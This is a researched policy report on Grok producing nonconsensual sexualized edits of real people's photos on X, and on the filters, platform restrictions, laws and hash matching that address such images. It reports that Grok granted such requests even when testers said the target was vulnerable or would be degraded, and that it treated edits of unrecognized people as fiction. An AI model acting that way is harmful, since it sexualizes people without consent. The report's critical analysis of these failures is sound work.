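Sora later let users animate photos of friends and relatives if they attested that everyone in the picture had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters, which was sensible, because a user who wants to humiliate a colleague can lie about consent.

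*Creating with Sora safely* contains no error rates, so the public can't tell how often the consent system failed. OpenAI published it on March 23, 2026, and announced the next day that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026). The product has been unavailable since April 26.

### Looking for faces after upload

YouTube's likeness detection searches for fakes made elsewhere. An adult who enrolls supplies a government-issued ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube computes a template of the face. Its software scans each new upload once for the faces of everyone enrolled. Rijo (2026) notes in *Likeness detection* that it doesn't scan older videos. Unlike hash matching, which can only find copies of known pictures, this method can find previously unseen fakes.

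Matches go into a review queue, where the enrolled person can file a privacy complaint, make a copyright claim or leave the video up. YouTube decides on privacy complaints and considers factors such as parody and satire. Since August 2026, a match can also become a "likeness claim" that blocks the video entirely. The uploader can dispute a claim on four grounds, including that the person does not appear in the video, which would apply to a false match. YouTube has not disclosed how many disputes succeed, according to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026).

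YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to famous people, then extended it to creators in its revenue-sharing program in October 2025, some politicians and journalists in March 2026, entertainers in April and adult creators generally in May. Android Authority reported that YouTube has effectively no strict test of who counts as a creator, so a newcomer can qualify. YouTube added voice matching in September (Macdonald, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, 2026). TikTok is at an earlier stage, with a tool introduced in November 2026 that is for politicians and accounts with many followers (CNA, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026).

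YouTube acknowledges on its help page that the tool misses some fakes and sometimes flags genuine footage, but it gives no error rates there. The only public indication of results is YouTube's remark, quoted in eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*, that the number of removals had been "very small". This could mean that YouTube has few harmful fakes, that people choose to leave most of them up, or that the software doesn't find them. YouTube also made the remark before likeness claims could block videos.

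Detection after upload would come too late for many of the people targeted through Grok, because their followers can see a picture as soon as it appears in the thread. But xAI controls the system that makes every picture Grok posts, so it could run the same check before publication. YouTube doesn't have this option for videos made with other companies' tools.

### Training a model to forget someone

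Researchers have also tried to remove particular people from a model, an approach called machine unlearning or concept erasure. After ordinary training, the developer adjusts the model so that a person's name no longer produces their face. The name might produce a generic face instead, while other names work roughly as before.

Erasing a face from a model can help an actress whose face the model has learned. It does nothing for a private woman, because the model never learned her face. It also does little to prevent edits to photos of the actress, since the source photo supplies her face. A model might not generate her image from her name but still alter any photograph of her.

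A model may forget a person only partly, and the process can damage its pictures of people with similar names or looks. Developers who release a model for download cannot control later training, which might restore what they removed. No developer appears to have published an error rate for this method in a commercial image editor.

### Why private people are the hardest to cover

A filter that protects people by recognizing their faces needs reference photos of them. A company can collect press photos of famous people without asking anyone, but it has no such reference for a woman with forty followers. Most of the targets that Fontana and colleagues found were neither celebrities nor politicians.

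YouTube stores each enrolled person's selfie video, full legal name and face template for up to three years after the person last signed in, and deletes them if the person leaves the program. To find enrolled people, it must also scan the faces of everyone else in new videos, including children. YouTube says that it discards those scans immediately and cannot use them to identify anyone who hasn't enrolled. It relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require agreement, for everyone else.

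Privacy advocates object that such programs could make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used* describes a conflict of interest between Google, which wants data to train its models, and its subsidiary YouTube, which needs its creators' trust.

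YouTube responds that enrollment does not give it permission to train generative models on the data. A separate, optional checkbox lets it use face and voice templates to improve likeness detection, and users can withdraw that consent. These limits address much of the worry about training, but they help less if later management changes the rules or if someone steals the data, because a person can't replace her face as she could a leaked password.

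The objection is even stronger for Grok's targets, because if X protected people through face enrollment, a woman would have to give a scan of her face to the company whose chatbot had digitally undressed her. An outside body could hold the data instead. TikTok already has a certified third party check people's identities (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*), although this doesn't by itself keep face templates away from the platform.

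Even a trusted system would leave some people unprotected. YouTube doesn't accept anyone under 18, and protecting children this way would mean collecting their biometric data, presumably through their parents. Many adults and children would also not think of enrolling until someone had already made a picture of them.

A social network also knows which account posted a photo, so it could allow only that account to request edits. This rule would need no biometrics and would protect private people by default. It would stop other users from asking the chatbot to alter a photo that someone posted of herself, but it would fail if another person had posted the photo or if the requester uploaded a copy.

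The simpler answer to the dilemma is to protect every real-looking person without identifying any of them. The service then only has to determine whether an edit is sexual, although that is harder than identifying the person.

### Why words and nudity are poor guides

Fontana and colleagues sorted the requests in their 1,526 confirmed cases into eleven types. They first had a language model summarize each conversation. They then used LLooM, a tool that also relies on language models, to find recurring types of request and score every conversation against each type.

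| What the user asked for | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualized outfit | 54.1% |
| Less clothing or more exposed skin | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| A change of material or transparency | 14.7% |
| Larger body parts | 10.3% |
| A change to the structure of a garment | 9.9% |
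| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A change to the face or expression | 5.1% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the types overlap, and three-quarters of the cases involved two or more.

Only about one case in twenty involved a request to replace someone's clothes with swimwear, although much of the public discussion in January was about bikinis. A filter that looked for swimwear words would have missed most of the other cases. Explicit requests to remove clothing or show more skin accounted for fewer than half. Many of the remaining requests used words that are also common in innocent requests for different clothes, poses or camera angles. In some cases, part of the meaning depended on an attached picture, so the text alone revealed little.

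These figures cover only requests that Grok granted after X announced its January restrictions. If X was already blocking swimwear words, the sample would be missing those requests, which may be why their share is so low even though bikini requests had been common in early January. The table is therefore a good guide to what got past Grok's safeguards at the time, but not to what abusers want in general.

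Nudity detectors can miss pictures that sexualize someone through her pose, her expression or a tight costume without showing any nudity. A company could set the detector to flag swimwear as well, but it would then block ordinary beach photos. The detector examines only the finished picture, but the abuse depends on what the edit changed. If a stranger asks for a woman's suit to be replaced with swimwear, the result is abusive, even though a similar picture would be harmless if she had been wearing swimwear in the source photo.

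A better filter therefore checks the request, the source photo and the result together. It should also compare the result with both the original photo and the previous version, because a series of small edits can add up to a large one. Fontana and colleagues recommend such checks before a picture appears in public.

### How well combined checks work

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). It used prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds, and in standard mode a grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. Checking the requests would have caught 77.2% of those 685, and checking the images would have caught 87.3%. Both checks together would have caught 96.1% and missed 27 images.

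If the two checks failed independently, we would expect only about 20 images to get past both. Requests that get past one check are thus somewhat more likely to get past the other, but the second check still caught more than two-thirds of the images that the image check missed.

When the model reasoned before drawing, the combined checks caught a smaller share, 87.5%, but the model produced far fewer forbidden images to begin with (6.7% instead of 22.0%) because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended safely.

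OpenAI later began analyzing the source image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. This addresses a weakness that Yang and colleagues found in an earlier OpenAI model, which allowed harmful edits at almost the same rate whatever the source image showed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the two new models showed an unsafe image for 0.52% and 1.04% of the sexual test prompts, compared with 2.07% for version 2.0.

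OpenAI notes that none of the differences between versions is statistically significant, so these results don't establish a steady improvement. The percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, in which the models would have shown one, two and four unsafe images. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 3%. OpenAI gives no separate figure for sexualized edits of real people, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the filters work on NSII in particular.

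OpenAI's filters looked much weaker in tests by Yang and colleagues than in OpenAI's own tests, partly because Yang and colleagues counted any picture returned for a harmful instruction as a failure, while OpenAI counted only pictures that its own grader judged unsafe.

Stricter filters also refuse more legitimate requests. In the 2025 tests on erotic content, which used 364 examples from human testers, OpenAI found that letting the chatbot itself refuse requests, on top of the other checks, raised the share of safe outcomes from 97.1% to 97.9% but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system granted from 91.2% to 88.4%. Those refusals are a fair reason to worry about overblocking, although wrongly refusing a picture usually harms the user less than wrongly granting one harms the target.

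The data from X allow a rough estimate of how often a filter on an embedded chatbot would wrongly refuse pictures. The model that Fontana and colleagues used to find NSII considered requests and pictures together, as a good filter would. It flagged 1,117 conversations that the human reviewer then judged not to be NSII, about one in 43 of all the conversations not confirmed as NSII. If X had run the same check before posting, it would have stopped all 1,526 confirmed cases but also refused those 1,117 pictures, some of which were probably borderline. It would still have missed the cases that the model failed to flag, and users would have changed their requests in response. But the model is free to download, and the researchers hadn't tried to build the best possible filter.

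## Did X's restrictions on images of real people hold?

X and xAI restricted Grok's image tools in stages between January and March 2026, but after each stage people could still use them in some way. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on its investigation of both companies, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes three ways to reach Grok: tagging its public account in a thread, opening a Grok tab inside X, or going to Grok's own website or app. Pictures made in the Grok tab, website or app stay private unless the user shares a link or posts them.

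In late December, X introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures in X that led to Grok's website. There the user could alter someone's photo, then download the result or post it on X.

### What X restricted, and when

X's January 14 statement contained two rules. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*, one applied to every user but only to Grok's public account. The other also covered the Grok tab, but only in countries where the pictures are illegal.

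| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9 | Only paying subscribers can request images from Grok's public account | The account, for subscribers; the Grok tab, website and app, free |
| January 14 | The public account no longer edits pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country | The Grok tab, website and app |
| January 14 | The public account and the Grok tab no longer make pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes where these are illegal | The Grok tab in other countries; the website and app everywhere |
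| By March 19 | Only subscribers can use the Imagine feature on Grok's website and app | Imagine, for subscribers; a limited number of free images in the website's and app's chat tab |

The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they began charging on January 8, while AI Forensics dates the change to January 9.

X did not say which countries its block covered. If someone in a particular country could still get a revealing picture from the Grok tab, the block might have failed, or X might never have applied it there.

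xAI described broader measures to the commissioner than X had announced. It said that on January 8 it stopped the public account from responding to requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. On January 14, it said, it extended this to the Grok tab, website and app for all users. But X's public statement announced no limits on the website or app, and reporters who tried them over the next two weeks could still get such pictures.

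### Tests in the first weeks

On January 15, Gizmodo got revealing pictures of Elon Musk from Grok's website and could still generate images for free in the Grok tab. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, listed reports from the same day by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge showing that Grok's website and app were still making photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain.

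The public account had become stricter. Conger and colleagues report that after January 14 it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the statement DW quoted, X ruled out "revealing clothing such as bikinis", so it could argue that a one-piece swimsuit isn't revealing, but that distinction would matter little to a woman who had posted a photo of herself fully clothed.

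*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) gives the clearest success rates, from the test that reporters ran on their own photos. Grok complied with 82% of the 55 requests in the first round, from January 14 to 16, as the new rules were taking effect, and 67% of the 43 in the second, on January 27 and 28. If Grok had not changed, a gap that large would still occur by chance roughly one time in ten, so the lower rate is weak evidence of improvement. By the second round, xAI had known about the problem for five days because Reuters had asked it for comment.

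Warnings did not stop Grok from complying. According to The Independent, in 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test can't show whether Grok would have refused those requests.

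On January 26, CBS journalists tested Grok on photos of a consenting colleague. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reported that Grok edited the photos to show the colleague in a transparent bikini, both in the free app and through the tool for verified users on X. This worked in Britain, the United States and the European Union. CBS News did not report how many attempts it made, so the test shows that the restrictions could fail but not how often.

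Grok's reply to CBS stated that it did not know who was in the photo and was therefore treating the edit as fiction. A chatbot's explanation may not match how its filters work. But if this one was accurate, Grok's default was to treat edits of people it did not recognize as fiction, while a cautious default would treat any realistic person as real. Grok's default would also give private people the least protection, because a chatbot is least likely to recognize them.

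Another test, by The Verge, suggested that Grok might be protecting women better than men. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a male reporter uploaded photos of himself, and Grok removed his clothing for free in its app, in the chatbot on X and on its website, which didn't require an account. But one man's photos can't establish a difference between the sexes, and the published results of the Reuters test don't separate the six men from the three women.

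### What reviewers found in spring and summer

NBC News in the spring and Wired in June mainly reviewed pictures that users had already made, so their reviews can't show how often attempts to make such images succeed. NBC found "dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos", according to NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. X's safety team responded that the company prohibits users from making nonconsensual explicit deepfakes or using its tools to undress real people.

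Wired checked hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website, and dozens led to sexualized images. IBTimes UK reports that the images included full nudity and sexual acts, and that some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier. Grok's site doesn't show when a picture was made, so some of them may have predated the restrictions. Users' creations are also private by default, so Wired could see only what people had chosen to share.

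Wired also made a few requests of its own. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them all, while Google's Gemini refused one and produced an image of a celebrity in response to another. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, told Wired that xAI had made some changes but still hadn't brought Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools.

The links on X show how the restrictions had changed the process. A user who made a picture on Grok's website had to decide to post it, as with any standalone tool. This gives the woman at the party some protection, because fewer of the pictures will appear under her own post, but it won't stop someone who is determined to put one there.

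### The rate after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on the public account after January. They found an NSII rate of about 3% for February and March. In three-fifths of the confirmed cases, the user had asked for more revealing clothing. X's January 14 rule should have stopped nearly all of these, since it covered this account and applied to all users in every country.

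The 3% is not comparable to Reuters' success rates. Fontana and colleagues looked only at conversations in which Grok made an image, so they did not count the requests for NSII that it refused. The share could be 3% whether a filter blocked nine in ten requests for NSII or one in ten.

The figure also can't show whether abuse fell after January, because there is no matching sample from before the restrictions. Even with one, comparing shares could mislead. Suppose Grok made 1,000 images a day before the restrictions, 100 of them NSII, and 100 a day afterwards, 10 of them NSII. The share would be 10% both times, although the number of abusive images had fallen by 90%. If charging had mainly driven away people with harmless requests, the share could even have risen while fewer people became targets. A fair comparison also needs the number of abusive images, which X has.

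### How much did the restrictions help?

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner was not satisfied, because X did not make clear what total it had halved, and xAI gave no figures for its website and app.

X reported a smaller drop than AI Forensics, which found that the share of the public account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen about fivefold by January 13 and 14. X may have used a different starting date or definition. It may also have counted only the violations it detected, in which case better detection would have raised the count and hidden some of the improvement.

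Most of that drop came before X announced the new rules on the evening of January 14, which fits xAI's statement that it had started blocking requests on January 8. X began charging at about the same time, but a rough calculation suggests that losing non-paying users was not the only cause. Before the change, verified users, who were mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the account's images. If they kept making the same requests and Grok kept granting them, the minimal-attire share of their images would have been 10% before the change, as it was afterwards. The share among everyone else would then have had to be about 65% to produce the overall figure of 53%. Paying and non-paying users could have differed that much, but it seems unlikely, so better filters probably explain a good part of the drop.

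Social Media Today was less favorable in June, arguing that xAI seemed to have restricted access instead of improving its safeguards. That fits the website better than the public account. It also conflicts with the view of researchers who told Wired that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the number of undressing images of real people. Fewer such images were appearing on X, and users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. Those complaints are useful evidence because people who want such images have no reason to exaggerate how well xAI blocks them.

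The companies say they learned of the problem and started their crisis protocol on December 28, but they did not introduce any technical measures until eleven days later. CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images covers almost exactly that period. In a privacy assessment updated in March, X cited the episode as evidence that its incident response had worked, but the commissioner disagreed.

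The companies blamed the delay's consequences partly on "adversarial users" who had deliberately got around the safeguards. AI Forensics wrote that users didn't need to get around them, because Grok complied with simple, direct requests. Both accounts can be true of different users, but AI Forensics' is more damaging for xAI, since a basic filter should catch a direct request.

xAI told the commissioner about further measures before the findings came out in June. It said that it had improved its ability to recognize requests to remove or alter clothing and to detect images of minors. It had also begun checking social media for pictures that broke its rules, and was testing a system that would consider the context of a request. The last of these comes closest to the whole-conversation checks that Fontana and colleagues recommend.

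The commissioner called the changes encouraging but concluded that the companies had not shown them to be effective. The companies rejected a recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator until they could show this, but agreed to an annual outside audit and quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards perform. If the commissioner publishes those statistics, they could provide a failure rate, which journalists' tests can't.

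### Does charging deter abuse?

X presented the charge as a safety measure, saying on January 14 that limiting image requests to subscribers would help ensure that people who abused Grok's account could "be held accountable". This is a reasonable argument, because a subscriber has given X payment details and is easier to trace than someone with a free, anonymous account. The charge should also deter people who would join in only because it was easy.

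When the restriction began, users who asked Grok's account for an image without having paid received a link to subscribe. Critics thought X was selling access to the abuse. A spokesperson for the British prime minister's office said the company had turned a feature for making unlawful images into "a premium service", and AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction". Lefkowitz, whose audit of 43 incidents Fontana and colleagues cite, argued that charging for the feature made money from it without addressing the risk.

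Charging clearly reduced the number of images. If verified users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78% with the same filters. Conger and colleagues also report a significant reduction after January 8. A 78% cut would have helped the women whose photos people were altering, whatever X's motives.

X's restrictions did much less to stop people who were willing to pay. By February only subscribers could request images from the public account, so the users Fontana and colleagues found requesting NSII were presumably all subscribers. One in five of them did so more than once, even though X could link each account to a payment.

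Accountability deters people only if they expect the company to act. X told the commissioner that it had suspended users for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, but the commissioner's findings do not include how many. The nine most active users in the sample averaged 34 confirmed cases each, which suggests that X was slow to stop at least some of them. They may have made most of their requests in the few days before X suspended them, but a simple limit on repeat violations should still have caught them sooner.

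There is no public data on how many people subscribed to make these pictures, so critics can't show how much X earned from them. But X could have made users traceable without profiting from the feature, for example by requiring a valid payment card and not charging it. That would have kept most of the accountability X described, though it would have lost the price's deterrent effect.

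## What must platforms take down, and does removal work?

When Grok's filters failed, the woman at the party could only try to have the picture removed after other people had seen it. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the main federal law on such removals. It makes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent a crime and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the law on May 19, 2025, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains.

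The surge on X came during that year, so the Act did not yet require X to remove anything. Requests to X apparently went unanswered, according to a legal scholar's article in The News Minute, *Grok produces sexualized photos of women and minors for users on X*. Ashley St. Clair said her complaints to X's staff "went nowhere".

### The criminal offense

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove four more things:

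- She did not consent to the publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The picture is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison for pictures of adults and three for pictures of minors. When the picture is of a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. Other, harsher laws cover CSAM.

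The offense is publishing, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it private does not commit it. This fits the older way of making NSII, in which someone had to decide to upload the result. On X, the requester writes a sentence and Grok's account publishes the picture. A prosecutor could argue that the requester caused the publication, because he knew the reply would be public. The requester could answer that he never saw the picture before it appeared. The scholar in The News Minute reads the criminal part as applying only to individuals who post, not to the platforms that distribute their posts. That reading doesn't settle who posted a picture when the account belongs to the company. No court appears to have ruled on this.

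The condition about voluntary exposure could also cause trouble for adult-content creators, who made up about 6% of the targets in the study by Fontana and colleagues. A defendant might argue that a creator had already shown her body commercially. She could reply that the fake shows an AI-generated body rather than her own, in a scene she never agreed to.

### Who has to remove images, and when

The removal duty applies to "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user content. A service also qualifies if it publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. Congress excluded email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content.

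X is clearly a forum for its users' content. The removal duty covers any intimate image "published on the covered platform" without the person's consent, and Congress made no exception for images that a platform's own chatbot posts.

It is harder to say whether the removal duty covers Grok's website, because the site mainly generates material. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, seems to interpret it broadly. In a warning letter to companies that sell nudifying tools, the FTC (2026) wrote that its staff had "reason to believe" each recipient was a covered platform. The FTC did not explain which part of the definition applied, and the letter was not a formal finding. Even if the FTC is right, removal on request does little about a picture in a private account, because the person depicted is unlikely to know it exists.

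A removal request must be in writing and include:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone she has authorized;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details;
- a way to contact her.

According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, the person depicted doesn't need an account on the platform to request removal and doesn't have to report every duplicate. Once the platform has a valid request, it must remove the image "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies", but Congress did not define either phrase. If "identical" means byte for byte the same, the requirement would not cover a copy that someone had cropped or saved at lower quality.

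A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring a thousand could cost a platform about $53 million. Only the FTC can seek those penalties, and the Act's removal provisions give the person pictured no right to sue a platform that ignores their request.

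### Nudity, see-through clothing and a bikini

Congress borrowed its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law on civil suits, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. A picture qualifies if it shows an identifiable person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple". It also qualifies if it shows the person in sexually explicit conduct, or with sexual fluids on or coming from the body.

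Suppose Grok makes three realistic edits of the woman's party photo.

| Edit | Is it an intimate image under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full nudity | Yes | It shows uncovered body parts that the definition names |
| See-through clothing, with those parts visible | Unclear | "Uncovered" could mean either bare or visible |
| An ordinary opaque bikini | No | Fabric covers all of those parts |

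In the see-through case, a platform that wanted to keep the picture up could argue that even thin fabric covers the body. The woman could argue that nobody would call a visible nipple covered, and that the harm to her is the same. Her reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the platform's is closer to the literal wording, and courts usually read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly.

The Act doesn't cover the bikini picture unless something else in it qualifies, such as a sexual act. Sexual fluid would also qualify, even on a fully dressed woman, so the Act could cover some pictures that a filter looking only for nudity would miss.

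The types of request that Fontana and colleagues found give a rough idea of how much of Grok's NSII falls outside the Act. Users asked for less clothing or more exposed skin in 42.2% of the confirmed cases and for a change of material or transparency in 14.7%. Together these make up at most 56.9% of cases, so at least 43% involved neither. Most of the pictures in that remainder were probably not intimate images under the Act, although some may have shown sexual fluids or acts. The share outside the Act is likely higher still, because many requests for less clothing would have produced images of people in underwear rather than nude.

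The criminal offense also requires a forgery that looks real, so an obviously fake picture doesn't qualify. In a Grok thread, the request appears just above the result, so every reader knows the picture is fake. The natural reading of the law is that a court should judge the picture alone, since anyone can copy it without the thread, but a defendant could cite the words "viewed as a whole" to argue that the thread counts too.

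The Act's removal provision doesn't repeat the requirement that a picture look real. It refers only to intimate images, and the Act treats a digital forgery as one kind of intimate image. A woman could therefore argue that X must remove even an unconvincing fake nude of her. But Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC's Take It Down Act Stakeholder Letter Signals a New Compliance Priority* (2026) describes the removal duty more narrowly, as covering AI-made images that "appear indistinguishable" from authentic ones.

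### When the platform's own chatbot made the picture

A duty to remove images only on request makes sense for uploads. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can't know which photos they posted without permission, but the person in a photo often can. Making the platform liable from the moment of upload would push it to check everything in advance and block a lot of lawful content.

That reasoning is much weaker for Grok. Before Grok's account posts a picture, xAI can check the source photo, the written request and the result. If a user asks Grok to undress a woman in someone else's post, xAI has better evidence of what is happening than it would have about almost any upload. Yet under the Act, xAI can let Grok post the picture, wait for the woman to find and report it, and then take up to two days to remove it.

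A post can spread widely before a two-day removal limit expires. The Taylor Swift post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours it was online.

A chatbot can also make new pictures faster than anyone can report them. Suppose the woman reports each picture the moment it appears and the platform always takes the full 48 hours. Then:

pictures online at any time = new pictures per day × 2 days

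If each picture stays online for two days before removal, one new picture a day keeps two online at all times, and ten a day keeps twenty, even if the platform meets every deadline. The removal rules do not require the platform to suspend the user who requested the pictures or to stop the chatbot from altering the same photo again.

Removal is still useful because pictures get past even good filters, and a search for a woman's name may turn up an old reply containing her picture months later. Intimate images from January 2026 that were still online on May 19 also came under the removal duty from that day.

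### Enforcement since May 2026

The first known conviction came before the removal duty began. James Strahler, 37, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, according to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and had harassed his victims through calls, texts and online posts. NCOSE also reports the first domain seizures under the Act, in which the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security took over CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two sites that distributed sexual deepfakes.

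These cases involved a persistent harasser and websites devoted to fakes. To enforce the removal duty, the FTC has so far mostly sent warnings. NCOSE lists X among 15 companies that received letters before the deadline about their obligations. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) began accepting public complaints about platforms that ignored requests or had no process for making them. It then sent warning letters to 12 sellers of nudifying tools. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "Platforms no longer have any excuses" when the agency announced those letters.

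The FTC was still inviting complaints on September 23 in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or a fine under the Act. Federal agencies often need more than a few months to investigate a company and bring a case, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that the FTC is ignoring complaints. Platforms don't yet know what the FTC will accept as reasonable efforts, or whether it will act against a large company.

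In January, the scholar in The News Minute expected Musk's renewed ties to President Trump to keep the federal government from taking serious action against X soon. The FTC's letter to X is weak evidence against that prediction because the agency sent similar letters to most of X's competitors.

### Britain's measures

British law puts more weight on prevention than American law does. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess how users might come across illegal content and to reduce that exposure, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro explain in their comparison of the two countries' laws. This duty doesn't depend on a victim's request. In February 2026, the British government also announced plans to make platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, the same limit as in the American law.

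On September 9, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. In 2025, Ofcom had proposed that some services use hash matching for this purpose. Hash matching lets a platform block a picture when someone uploads it again, so the person pictured doesn't have to find and report each copy.

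### How hash matching works

Hash matching compares short fingerprints of pictures instead of the pictures themselves. The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. For photos, platforms usually prefer a perceptual hash, which stays almost the same when someone shrinks a picture or saves it at lower quality. PDQ, a method that Meta released in 2019, works as follows:

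1. The software reduces the picture to a grayscale version of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It describes that version as a mixture of light-and-dark patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps 256 numbers that measure the broader ones.
3. It replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the median of the 256, and with a 0 if it is not. The resulting string of 256 digits is the fingerprint.
4. When someone uploads a picture, the software computes its fingerprint and counts how many digits differ from each fingerprint on a list of known images.
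5. If the difference is small enough, commonly 31 digits or fewer, the software reports a match.

The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of their 256 digits. If each digit were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 8, so a difference of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, which would practically never happen by chance. Digits from real photos aren't independent, so false matches do happen, but a list of fingerprints can grow far longer than a list of faces before false matches become a serious problem.

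StopNCII.org, a free service run by a British charity, lets adults share an image's fingerprint with many companies at once. The user's own phone or computer calculates the fingerprint and sends only that, so nobody at the charity sees the image. Participating platforms then look for matches and decide under their own rules whether to remove them. The FTC's guidance encourages, but does not require, platforms to use hashing and to share their fingerprints with StopNCII or, for images of minors, with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's Take It Down service.

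Fingerprinting works well against copies. If someone saves Grok's picture of the woman and posts it on Instagram a month later, the fingerprint can still match it, even though the thread that showed it was fake is gone.

Fingerprinting works poorly against a chatbot that keeps making new pictures. If the next user asks for a different pose and background, the pattern of light and dark changes, and the old fingerprint won't match. Somebody has to find the new picture and fingerprint it too. The American duty to remove "identical" copies doesn't cover the new picture, so the woman shown in it would also need to send a new removal request.

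Small edits can also cause false matches. Image-editing models keep most of the source photo, so a picture in which only the woman's clothes have changed may have a fingerprint close to that of the original. A platform that loosened its threshold to catch more variants could block the ordinary party photo she posted herself. Matching faces, as YouTube does, would find variants more reliably, but it requires her biometric data.

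xAI could make hash matching more useful by fingerprinting every picture as Grok generates it. If a woman reported one, X could then look for copies across the network immediately and also pull up the other pictures Grok had made from the same source photo. An upload from an unknown tool doesn't come with that record.

### Do platforms remove what people report?

The best experiment on X's reporting system predates the removal duty. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues posted AI-generated nudes on X, then reported 25 as nonconsensual nudity and another 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within about a day, but none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks.

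With only 25 reports, a true removal rate for nonconsensual nudity as high as about 11% could still have produced no removals. But chance can't explain a difference of 25 removals to none. The pictures were made for the study and had no real victim, so X might have treated a report from an actual victim differently, though St. Clair's experience gives little reason to think so.

The most likely explanation is legal. Under US copyright law, a platform can lose its protection from damages if it doesn't promptly remove infringing material after a proper notice. In 2024, platforms faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a report of nonconsensual nudity. X evidently had the staff and software to remove pictures within a day when it had a legal reason to. That is encouraging for supporters of the Take It Down Act, which creates a legal reason to remove nonconsensual nudity, but only if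 X expects the FTC to enforce it.

Copyright may remain useful to some of Grok's targets because it has no nudity requirement. A woman who took the original photo herself normally owns the copyright in it, and she could argue that a bikini edit copies it without permission. She might get the edit removed faster as the photo's owner than as the person in it, which seems perverse. If a friend took the photo, the friend probably owns the copyright and would have to make the claim. X could also dispute whether the edit infringes.

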